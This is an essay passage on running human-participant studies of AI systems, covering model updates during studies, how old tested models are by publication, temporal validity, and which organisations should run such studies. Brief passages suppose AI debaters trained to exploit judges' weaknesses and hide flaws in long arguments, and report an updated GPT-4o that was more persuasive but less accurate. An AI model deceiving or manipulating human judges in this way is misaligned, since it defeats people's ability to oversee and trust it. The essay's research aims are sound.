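A team that shows its debates to real people gets a result about those people and one particular model. The company that provides the model may alter it during the study, which can make the result wrong. It may also replace the model before anyone reads the paper, in which case the result is still correct but describes a model that readers may have stopped using.

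### Changes during the study

One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about planning a cybersecurity study when public models could run code and install software tools. Later, supposedly the same model began refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier snapshot. The practitioner said that a team that ran a three-month study without noticing such an update would be "comparing apples and oranges." Unlike a drug's formula in a clinical trial, a model can change partway through a study. Of the nine methodological problems Paskov and colleagues drew from their interviews, they considered this the only one specific to language models.

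The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by writing prompts for one of OpenAI's image generators. By default, the newer generator, DALL-E 3, sent each prompt to GPT-4, which rewrote it without notifying the user. The researchers left this feature on for one group and mostly suppressed it for another with a hidden instruction. The rewriting eliminated 58% of the improvement that DALL-E 3 offered over DALL-E 2. A company that switched on such a feature during a study could therefore change the results by more than half the gap between two model generations without changing the model's name.

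A model update can bias a comparison if it reaches more of one group than the other. Suppose 60% of judges find the honest answer after a debate and 52% after hearing a single adviser, so debate adds 8 points. In April, an update makes the AI clearer and raises both figures by 6 points. A team that tests debate in March and the adviser in April will see 60% against 58% and conclude that debate adds only 2 points. If the team instead randomly assigns each judge to one of the two procedures throughout March and April, the update helps both groups equally and the difference is still 8 points.

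An update can also change the effect itself. If debate adds 8 points before the update and 4 after it, a study with half its participants in each period will find an average effect of 6 points. That is a fair estimate for the two months as a whole, although neither version of the model had an effect of 6. A company whose staff will keep using the service through updates may want this average. Someone deciding whether the current version is safe needs the later figure of 4. Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* that the usual definition of a causal effect assumes that the treatment has no hidden variations.

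Random assignment does not help when the groups use different versions of the model at the same time. This could happen if the company updates paid accounts first and only one group has paid accounts. Participants may also quit in frustration if the updated model starts refusing their requests. If people quit the AI group while nobody leaves the group without AI, the remaining participants in the two groups are no longer comparable.

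The best protection is a guarantee from the company that one snapshot will stay available and unchanged until the study ends. The practitioners also wanted version identifiers to cover the whole configuration, because the safety filters and hidden instructions can change while a dated model name stays the same. For models too sensitive to release, they suggested access through a secure research environment. A team that uses a model with downloadable weights can keep its own copy and needs no guarantee, but that model may be weaker than the one it wants to study.

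Without a guarantee, the team can at least find out when the model changes. It should log the time, settings and version identifier of every response. It can also send the model the same 50 test prompts each day. If the model normally refuses 2% of them, four or more refusals will occur by chance on fewer than one day in fifty. If an update raises the rate to 20%, the chance of at least four refusals on the first day is over 99%. The prompts should resemble the study's own tasks, since an update may affect responses on only some topics.

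The team should also assign people to every group on every day of the study, in small blocks, so that the groups are balanced both before and after any update. It can then report the results from each period separately. Keeping the study short also helps. Jahani and colleagues collected all their data in eight days in December 2023, with people using the different image generators at the same time.

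### Results that come out after the model's successor

Model age is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tested it. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, calculated it for 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated language models. Where a study tested several models, she used the newest. The median was 474 days, or nearly 16 months. In 91% of the cases where she could identify a successor, the developer had released the successor before the study came out.

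The median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. Over the same years, the share of studies published after a successor had been released rose from 69% to 97%. Part of the early increase was unavoidable because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so no study published in 2023 could have covered a two-year-old version. Gabashvili took most of the early studies from existing reviews and most of the later ones from new searches, so comparisons between years are rough. More than three quarters of the publications were about health.

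Many people blame slow journals, but the delay has two parts:

model age at publication = model age at submission + time in review

In the journal articles with usable dates, Gabashvili found a median of 299 days between the model's release and submission, and 137 between submission and publication. Halving the first period would save about 150 days at the median, and halving the second about 70. Of the 494 articles published after a successor model's release, 398 (80.6%) were submitted after it too, so even an instant review would have been too late for them.

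Only about a third of the journal articles gave a date of receipt, and the rest may differ. The time before submission also includes any months a paper spent at journals that rejected it, so peer review may cause more of the delay than was measured.

It is unclear whether studies take longer when they involve people. Gabashvili compared evaluations in which people assessed the model's answers with those in which software did. The median model was 315 days old when people did the assessing and 261 days old when software did, measured when a journal received the paper or it appeared as a preprint. After adjustment for other differences, the models assessed by people were 16% older, but the 95% interval ran from 21% younger to 69% older. The comparison included only 60 human evaluations, and reading a chatbot's answers is much quicker than running an experiment on hundreds of participants.

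Randomized trials provide a closer comparison. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched the medical literature from January 2023 to June 2026 and collected 11,628 records. Only 84 were randomized trials, of which 58 named a model. After adjustment for publication date, these trials tested models 4.6 quarters (about 14 months) older than other empirical studies did. The typical trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the typical preprint. The size of the gap is uncertain, because a second analysis, based on averages instead of medians, put it at only 1.6 quarters (about 5 months), which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

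Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the gap to researchers' choice of model rather than the length of trials. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies.

This argument is weaker than it looks. A team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was new and popular, and published in 2025 would count as having tested a discontinued family only because the trial took so long. Only 22 trials tested current families, and those were probably the quicker ones. The main analysis also did not assume that a study had used the earliest version of the family it named, so a trial of an old GPT-4 could look up to date. The choice of model and the length of the trial probably both matter. The researchers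 advise teams either to commit to the newest model available when they register their plan or to treat the model as a replaceable part, which is sensible whichever matters more.

Preprints avoid the wait for review. In Gabashvili's data, the median model age was 218 days for preprints and 505 days for journal articles. But at submission, preprints tested models about 109 days newer than those in journal articles, after adjustment, so faster publication explains only part of the difference. The two groups may come from different kinds of teams, and the 109-day gap did not hold up in a fuller analysis.

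Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, found an even larger contrast among 40 studies that he picked for their variety, with a median delay of 56 days for preprints and 395 for journal articles. The sample is too small and selective to show how common such delays are, but it does show that a preprint can be out of date. In three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested had been released 455 to 722 days earlier.

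Old results do less harm if readers can tell how old they are. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked whether readers could do so for 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. Their findings and those of the two much smaller audits suggest that readers often cannot tell how old the results are.

| Audit | Studies checked | Information reported | Share |
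|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Full texts | The date of the test | 18% |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Full texts on reasoning models | Whether reasoning was on or off | 21% |
| Iacono | 40 varied studies | A dated snapshot or something as precise | 18% |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 58 medical trials | Enough to tell which version the trial used | 50% |

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far each tested model was behind the best one available on the day of the test. They used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.5 points, somewhat more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Many teams were therefore behind before they began writing, some because they used old models and others because they used a cheaper version when the company already offered a better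 one. But Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models the researchers had tested. A general claim such as "People can judge debates between AI systems" may be false by the time the paper is out. A sentence that gives the date and the model tested will still be true in ten years, for example "In June 2026, judges who read debates between two copies of this snapshot chose the honest side 61% of the time."

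### Whether people stay the same

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell expected findings about people to stay at least partly useful if another AI alignment method replaced debate: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." If they are right, a study's findings about human judgment should remain useful after the model it used is replaced.

The political scientist Kevin Munger takes a less comforting view in *Temporal Validity*. He describes the problem as a form of external validity, the question of whether a finding holds outside the original study, in which the new setting is the future. As Jang and colleagues explain his argument, researchers need to know about a new setting to apply a finding there. Prediction applies a finding to the future, which nobody can know about. Findings therefore lose their value over time, at a rate that nobody can predict.

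Rubin reports in *Contained Experiments, Reproducibility Crisis?, Six Types of Metascience, and Personal Predictions* that Munger has since suggested comparing how long an experiment takes with how quickly its subject changes. Kindergarten changes slowly, but measuring its effect on lifetime earnings takes decades, so a repeat of the study may well give a different answer. A repeat of a one-week experiment on how people judge debates is much more likely to give the same answer, at least until a new model is released.

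In an experiment by Jahani and colleagues, people adapted quickly to a new model. Those using DALL-E 3 made pictures closer to the target than those using DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, which produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from differences in what people wrote. Nobody had told them which model they were using, and they had at most 25 minutes, so they must have adjusted by trial and error.

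The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so the groups were comparable and presumably equally able to learn, but they behaved differently because they used different models. Irving and Askell's claim is therefore more plausible for general features of human reasoning, such as a tendency to accept arguments that confirm a bias, than for how people act with a particular system. A judge reading a finished debate has fewer chances to experiment than someone writing ten prompts for a picture, though a judge who can question the debaters has more chances than one who can only read.

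People's skill with a model can also change while the model stays the same. One of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from AI today but succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Another complained that studies confuse how well people can use a model now with how well they will use it a few years after its release. A company deciding whether a release is safe needs to know about later use, but a study done before release measures only current use. METR's repeated trial found a slowdown at first and an apparent speedup within a year, but the tools were newer and the users more experienced, so it cannot separate the effects of the two.

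Jang and colleagues think Munger is too pessimistic because many of these changes are adaptations, which researchers can study and sometimes anticipate. They give the example of publishing hospitals' death rates after surgery, which rewarded hospitals for choosing healthier patients and seems to have left sicker patients worse off. Someone who had thought about the hospitals' incentives could have foreseen the danger.

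The same reasoning applies to debate, since training encourages debaters to exploit judges' weaknesses. A finding that people resist misleading arguments may stop being true as debaters get better, while a finding that people fall for a certain trick should last longer, unless someone trains the judges to spot it. Irving and Askell similarly thought a negative result might be easier to trust than a positive one, because they believed alignment becomes harder as systems improve.

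Iacono offers a rough guide to which claims need checking soonest. Accuracy scores, rankings and statements about what AI cannot do may go out of date with the next release. Patterns of error can persist even when scores change. Findings about trust, learning or work routines often last longer, though they still depend on what the model could do. Iacono has not tested the guide and presents it as an aid to reporting, not a way to predict exactly when findings will go out of date.

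### Designs that age better

The simplest improvement is to use several models at once, as some large experiments on AI persuasion have done. A team with 1,200 judges could assign 200 to each of six models, with 100 in the debate condition and 100 in the single-adviser condition. If the effect of debate is similar for all six models, the team can estimate the average effect to within about 6 percentage points either way, as precisely as if all the judges had used one model. The team also learns whether the effect holds for more than one company's product.

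If the six models differ in capability, the team can look for a trend. Suppose debate adds 12 points with the weakest model and a little less with each stronger one, down to 2 points with the strongest. The team would then forecast that debate will add nothing with the next model, but this forecast is much less precise than the estimate of the average effect. If the models are evenly spaced on a capability index and the trend is a straight line, then with the same 1,200 judges the team can predict the effect for the next model only to within about 13 points either way. The prediction will be worse if the next model has an ability that none of the six had, such as hiding an error in a thousand-step argument.

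Comparing procedures takes less work, because one good model may be enough. Irving and Askell thought that a finding that one form of debate is reliably better than another might be more likely to hold for future systems than one that a particular form leads judges to the truth. If a model update helps judges equally under both procedures, the comparison still holds. But a stronger model can reverse the ranking. For example, letting debaters write at length may help judges when the debaters are honest but clumsy, and hurt when they have learned to hide weak points in long arguments. A comparison also cannot show that the better procedure is good enough for supervising a dangerous system.

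Scheduled repeats require fewer assumptions about the future, because the team measures again. In the best repeat, the team assigns some of the new participants to the old model. Suppose judges scored 60% last year with the old model, and new judges now score 64% with the old model and 70% with the new one. Then 4 points of the increase come from differences between the two groups of judges or their experience with AI, and 6 come from the model. The team needs the old snapshot for this comparison, so it should plan the repeat before the company withdraws that snapshot.

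Repeating a study when the model changes takes many participants. Detecting a 10-point advantage for debate takes nearly 800 judges, and showing that it has since disappeared takes about 3,100 across the original study and the repeat, because both estimates contain random error. A team that studies crowdworkers may be able to recruit that many, but a team that studies virologists usually can't, and would do better to compare procedures using the newest model it can get.

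Rerunning old prompts on a new model requires no new participants, but in Jahani and colleagues' experiment it would have missed almost half of the gain. It is also of little use for debate, where people have to read and judge the new arguments.

Companies often give a new version of a product to some users before others, and a practitioner cited by Paskov and colleagues suggested using these staged releases for research. If a company chose the early users at random, researchers could compare the old and new versions at the same time for little extra money. The users would still need to know that they were part of a study.

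Between repeats, a team can keep simpler records, such as how often judges ask questions or which claims they check. *Knowledge Decays*, an earlier paper by Munger, points out that researchers can keep such descriptions up to date much more cheaply than they can repeat experiments. A sudden change in the records would be a good reason to bring the next experiment forward. Few teams currently update their results. Iacono found that only three of his 40 studies clearly reran any tests on a newer model.

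### Faster evidence and its risks

Some researchers want to change how society uses evidence as well as how scientists produce it. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) argues that research on the harms of social media and AI is too slow to hold companies to account. A summary from the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, describes a cycle in which companies leave safety research to independent scientists, who lack money and data. Good evidence then arrives late, governments struggle to regulate without it, and companies have even less reason to pay for research.

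Orben and Matias propose "minimum viable evidence," a lower standard of proof for starting to test a remedy. They say scientists now often have to show that a technology causes harm before they can test a safer design. They would study harms and test remedies in parallel. Panels of experts, members of the public or affected communities could decide how much evidence is enough, and would ask for less when a company obstructs independent research. Public registries would collect reports of harm, as existing ones do for polluted water and car crashes.

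People who act early may spend time and money on harms that turn out not to exist, or adopt remedies that do damage. The proposal limits this risk because its lower standard applies to testing a remedy, not to imposing it on everyone. That distinction may be hard to maintain under political pressure, since an official test can look like confirmation that the harm is real.

Registries have a different weakness, which is that the number of reports depends partly on how many people use a product. A product with 100 reports of harm and 10 million users has a lower rate of reports than one with 20 reports and a million users. Even the rates can mislead, because a news story may prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored. Registries are therefore better for deciding what to investigate than for measuring how common a harm is.

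Asking for less evidence when a company obstructs research gives the company a reason to cooperate. It is also fair to suspect a company that hides its data. But companies sometimes withhold data to protect users' privacy, and a panel would need to distinguish this from obstruction.

A lab studying debate could apply the same idea on a small scale. If a pilot suggests that judges fall for a certain kind of argument, the lab can test a remedy in its next study without waiting a year for a precise estimate. It can randomly assign half of the judges to receive a short warning about the argument. The unwarned judges will show how often the argument works, and the difference between the groups will show whether the warning helps or just makes judges distrust honest debaters too.

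## Choosing who employs the researchers and who runs the study

A lab's own researchers can often try a new model the day it is ready, but they may need the lab's permission to publish what people did with it. University psychologists may wait months for the model, though they can usually publish freely. Someone also needs the power to insist on model snapshots, preregistration and ethics review, and who has it depends largely on how the organizations divide the work.

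Arrangements for employing researchers and running a study differ in who holds the ethics approval, who can change the design, who controls access to the model, who decides on publication, and how long the results take to come out. Three finished studies show how much these can vary.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's AI mediator. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab shared a project on emotional use of ChatGPT, which included the four-week trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities measured how far 19 language models could shift the political opinions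 of 76,977 people.

| | DeepMind's Habermas Machine | OpenAI and MIT's trial | UK persuasion experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval | DeepMind's internal committee | WCG, an outside board, on a joint application | Committees at Oxford, MIT and the institute |
| Changes to the design | The DeepMind team | OpenAI and MIT | The institute and its academic partners |
| Access to the model | DeepMind | OpenAI | The team for open models, companies for the rest |
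| Publication | DeepMind, as the employer | Joint announcement, with a report from each side | The institute and its academic partners |
| Time from data collection to release | About 14 months | Probably about 4 months | About 2 months |

The times are not directly comparable. Tessler and colleagues published in *Science* more than five months after submitting the paper, whereas the other two teams released preprints. The four-month figure is counted from a November 2024 survey of ChatGPT users, and the trial probably took place at about the same time. The tasks also differed, since conversations in the persuasion experiments lasted nine minutes on average. With one study for each arrangement, nobody can tell how much of the difference in speed comes from who employed the researchers.

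### Social scientists inside a lab

In a typical session with the Habermas Machine, about five people in the UK privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted 16 statements of the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, so the system could show the group a likely favorite. The members then wrote criticisms, which the system used to revise the statement.

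Working inside one company made it easy to alternate between studying people and changing the model. Tessler and colleagues trained their system on ratings collected from 2,473 people over successive rounds. For the seven evaluation experiments that followed, they preregistered the sample sizes, exclusion rules and main analyses. The team could experiment freely in the early rounds and still finish with a confirmatory test.

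In one of these experiments, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. The groups chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. In other experiments, using the machine also made groups less divided. The gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points, but it did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

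DeepMind was judging its own invention, however, and the researchers acknowledge that the human mediators were amateurs. A company with a rival product might have hired professionals. The paper's abstract also lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to reflect the writer's own opinion, but their ratings of how fairly the two sets of statements summarized the group's opinions did not differ significantly.

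The paper by Tessler and colleagues declares no competing interests, although all 12 authors list DeepMind as an affiliation. Readers could see who employed them, but a company that sells AI benefits from evidence that AI mediates better than people. It is also hard to tell who counted as an insider, because DeepMind's web page for the paper marks four of the 12 as external.

The team published its questions and participants' responses, so outsiders can check much of the analysis. But they cannot rerun the experiments on the same system, because DeepMind never released Chinchilla, the model it was built on. Chinchilla was also about two and a half years old when the paper came out. Lab employees may have access to the newest models, but a team that has spent months training its own system has good reason to stay with an older one.

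A lab can abandon an in-house project as easily as it can start one. OpenAI ran its debates between people under a similar arrangement, and stopped without a confirmatory study once the main researchers turned to other work. A university partner with its own grant and a student whose thesis depended on the project might have kept it going.

### A lab and a university with split roles

According to OpenAI and MIT's joint announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI analyzed how people were already using ChatGPT, and the MIT team ran a randomized trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both parts. OpenAI used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations so that nobody at the company had to read them.

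For the trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. This made nine groups. Participants were to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100 for finishing. The researchers tested the procedure on about 100 people before they preregistered their questions.

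In an early sample of ordinary conversations from OpenAI's records, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common with voice as with text. The trial assigned people to voice at random and found no clear evidence that they had more emotional conversations. People who want such conversations probably choose voice more often, which either part of the study could have missed on its own. Without the trial, the records could have misled readers into thinking that talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot.

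OpenAI still had considerable control, because it supplied the accounts and removed personal information from the conversations before passing them to MIT. Removing this information protected participants, but MIT received data the company had already edited. The analysis of ordinary use is even harder to check, because OpenAI ran it and did not store the conversations for the study.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialized less, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain both changes. A tenth group of 109 people, the average size of the other nine, would have cost about $10,900 in payments. Comparing that group with everyone else could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. Phang and colleagues say they would include such a group if they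 ran the study again.

There is no evidence that OpenAI opposed a group without a chatbot. But comparing versions of ChatGPT with each other is less threatening to the company than comparing ChatGPT with no chatbot. A university with the final say over the comparison groups can insist on including a group without a chatbot, if it will risk losing the company's cooperation.

The partnership also didn't prevent more ordinary problems with the trial. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%) completed it, and those who left may have included people whom the chatbot had upset. Voice users spent about six minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with just over four for text users. Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent in their main comparisons, so their finding that voice users were less lonely excludes any harm that voice does by encouraging longer conversations.

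A lab can influence such a partnership even without paying the academics. The academics in Meta's 2020 election project took no money from the company but depended on it for data. Foundations funded Social Science One, but it still received its main dataset late. Outside funding makes it easier for researchers to report bad news, but it doesn't ensure that the company delivers what they need.

### A government institute with academics

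In the UK experiments, people rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model instructed to change their mind. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford psychologist, was a senior author on both this work and the Habermas Machine paper, so the difference between the two arrangements is not simply one between academic and industry researchers.

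Hackenburg and colleagues ran three large studies in five months and preregistered all of them. They used conversations from the first study to train more persuasive models for the second, and used the third to take up questions that the first two had left open. This was a good way to learn quickly, because the researchers could change direction between studies without changing any study's plan partway through.

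They could also add new models as they went. The third study included a version of GPT-4o dated March 27, 2025, which was less than four months old when the results came out in July, compared with a median age of nearly 16 months in Gabashvili's data.

Independence from the companies matters most when a result is unwelcome. The March version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 3.5 percentage points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to delay a paper by its own staff showing that an update had made its model more persuasive and less accurate, but it had no power to delay one by a government institute and four universities.

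The researchers could not find out what OpenAI had changed, though an OpenAI employee could have looked it up. The companies' secrecy also limited the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues could change the training of open models, but with most closed models they could only generate several replies and have another model choose the most persuasive. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the open models' persuasive effect but only about 0.6 points to that of the closed models. The team suspected that the closed models' replies were too similar to leave much choice, but could not inspect the training to check.

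A government institute may also hesitate to publish a finding that would embarrass a minister or annoy a company whose next model it hopes to test before release. Three ethics committees give participants more protection, but a team that needs all three to approve a change could lose weeks.

Even a study done quickly goes out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* argued in March 2026 that existing studies often could not show how persuasive the leading models were, partly because many had tested earlier ones. By then, the newest version of GPT-4o tested in the UK experiments was a year old. An institute with permanent staff and funding can repeat such a study more easily than academics whose grant has ended.

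### Outside researchers embedded in a lab

Researchers can also work inside a lab while another organization employs them, as METR's team does at Anthropic. METR's November reports assessed Anthropic's evidence about its own models and were not experiments on people, so there is no finished study with human participants to judge this arrangement by.

Embedding a psychologist in the lab could solve several practical problems for a study of human judgment. The psychologist would hear about a model update before it spoiled an experiment, and could examine the system's hidden instructions and safety filters. The lab would also gain expertise it may lack. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, 12 had a specialist in the subject on the team, but only eight had a social scientist.

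Embedding researchers in a lab does little about the lab's power to end the arrangement. Researchers who eat lunch with a team every day may also find it harder to write that the team's model misleads users. The researcher's own institution should therefore keep paying the salary and hold the ethics approval, and a colleague who has never worked at the lab should analyze the main result. This would avoid the choice between raw data and independence that the academics in Meta's project faced.

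### Phased roll-outs as natural experiments

A phased roll-out, in which some users get a new feature before others, lets researchers compare the two groups cheaply and without recruiting participants. The people in the study are also the product's real users.

Suppose a company gives its chatbot a feature that warns people about misleading arguments, first in Ireland and three months later in Portugal. The company tests samples of users in both countries before the Irish launch and again just before the Portuguese one.

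| | Before the Irish launch | Three months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish users who accept a false claim | 40% | 34% | −6 points |
| Portuguese users who accept it | 46% | 44% | −2 points |

The second test alone suggests that the feature reduces mistakes by ten points, but the Irish users were already doing better before they had it. Subtracting the Portuguese change from the Irish change gives a reduction of four points. This is a fair estimate if users in the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the feature. An Irish news story about chatbots could easily make that assumption false.

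Testing more users in each country does not remove chance differences between countries. If countries' results drift apart by chance with a standard deviation of three points, comparing one country with another has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, even with millions of users. Comparing ten early countries with ten late ones lowers that minimum to 1.3 points. Choosing the early users by lottery is better still, and it need not slow the launch. Giving paying customers the feature first is a poor substitute because they probably use the product differently.

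Late users may also get the feature another way, perhaps by borrowing a friend's account or switching to a competitor's chatbot. If they do, the comparison will tend to underestimate the effect.

Roll-outs speed up data collection but leave nearly every decision to the company. They can also make it harder to get consent, because the company may see the launch as ordinary business and academics may see the results as existing data. Facebook's experiment on users' moods went ahead without independent review for a similar reason. Phang and colleagues say that platform users should know about experiments on emotional well-being and choose whether to join. A company that follows this principle can invite users to take part before it randomly assigns them, though volunteers may differ from other users.

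### Allowing for unfinished studies

Finished studies give too favorable a picture of any arrangement. Suppose labs start 20 studies of people and finish and publish four, while universities start five and also finish and publish four. Someone who collects the published papers may think the arrangements work equally well, even though the labs finished 20% of their studies and the universities 80%.

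Nobody knows the real figures, partly because companies disclose so little. Academics can fail without a lab's involvement, as the Zurich researchers did when they dropped their Reddit paper. If officials cancelled a government study, it might leave no public trace.

Ethics committees could help, because they see most studies before anyone knows the result. A lab, university or institute could publish a yearly list of the human-participant studies its committee approved and what happened to each one. A short note such as "stopped because the model was withdrawn" or "finished, not published" would usually be enough detail. Secret projects could appear as a number.

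### A guide for three common cases

The best arrangement depends on what will happen if the answer is wrong.

| | Two-week design question | Claim meant for publication | Test for a release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the study | The lab's own team | A university or public institute | An outside evaluator or public institute |
| Ethics approval | An umbrella protocol already in place | The university or an independent board | Approval obtained before the model is ready |
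| Who can change the design | The lab, within the protocol | The outside team, until it preregisters | The evaluator, until testing begins |
| Model | Whatever the lab is developing | A public snapshot if possible | The exact system the company plans to release |
| Who decides on publication | The lab | The outside team | The evaluator, with dangerous details removed |
| Time to allow | Two weeks | Several months to a year | Set before the launch date |

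For a design question, such as whether judges should read two AI debaters' arguments side by side or one after the other, the lab should run the study alone, since negotiating with a university would take longer than the study. It can have AI agents try the procedure first, as the company practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues.

If the lab recruits 400 judges, it can reliably detect a rise in accuracy from 50% to 64%, but not a much smaller one. When the two layouts perform about equally, the lab can pick the simpler one and move on. A mistake will probably delay the lab by another two weeks. The lab should record the result but not announce it as a discovery about how people judge arguments.

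Any team can use public models to test, for publication, whether debate helps people catch an AI's false statements, so the study may not need a lab's help. If it needs an unreleased model, the OpenAI and MIT project is a reasonable starting point, but the university should have more control. The university should choose the comparison groups, including one without AI if the paper will make claims about the effects of using AI. It should also carry out the random assignment and keep its own copy of the data. If the lab is paying, it should hand over the whole budget before the first participant starts, so it cannot withdraw the money after a disappointing pilot.

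A release decision might depend on whether a new model helps beginners do something dangerous. The lab should run its own tests early, because its staff know the model best and may find a problem while it is still easy to fix. But someone who does not profit from the launch should run the test that counts toward the decision. The lab and the evaluator should write down in advance which results would delay the release. One practitioner also suggested asking decision-makers beforehand how well the test task represents the real danger. An honest answer is much harder to get once everyone knows whether the model has passed.

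Participants will know whether they are using AI, but the people who grade their work do not have to. The same practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route to causing harm does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody tested. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend basing policy on several studies of different kinds. A phased roll-out after a model passes can provide some of that evidence, but it cannot replace the first test because early users will already have the model.

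Outside testing takes time and increases the risk of leaks, and a company may fear that a competitor will launch first. These are reasons to recruit participants and obtain ethics approval before the model is finished. If the results are not ready by the planned launch date, the company should postpone the launch or restrict who can use the model. Otherwise it could avoid an unwelcome result by starting the test too late.
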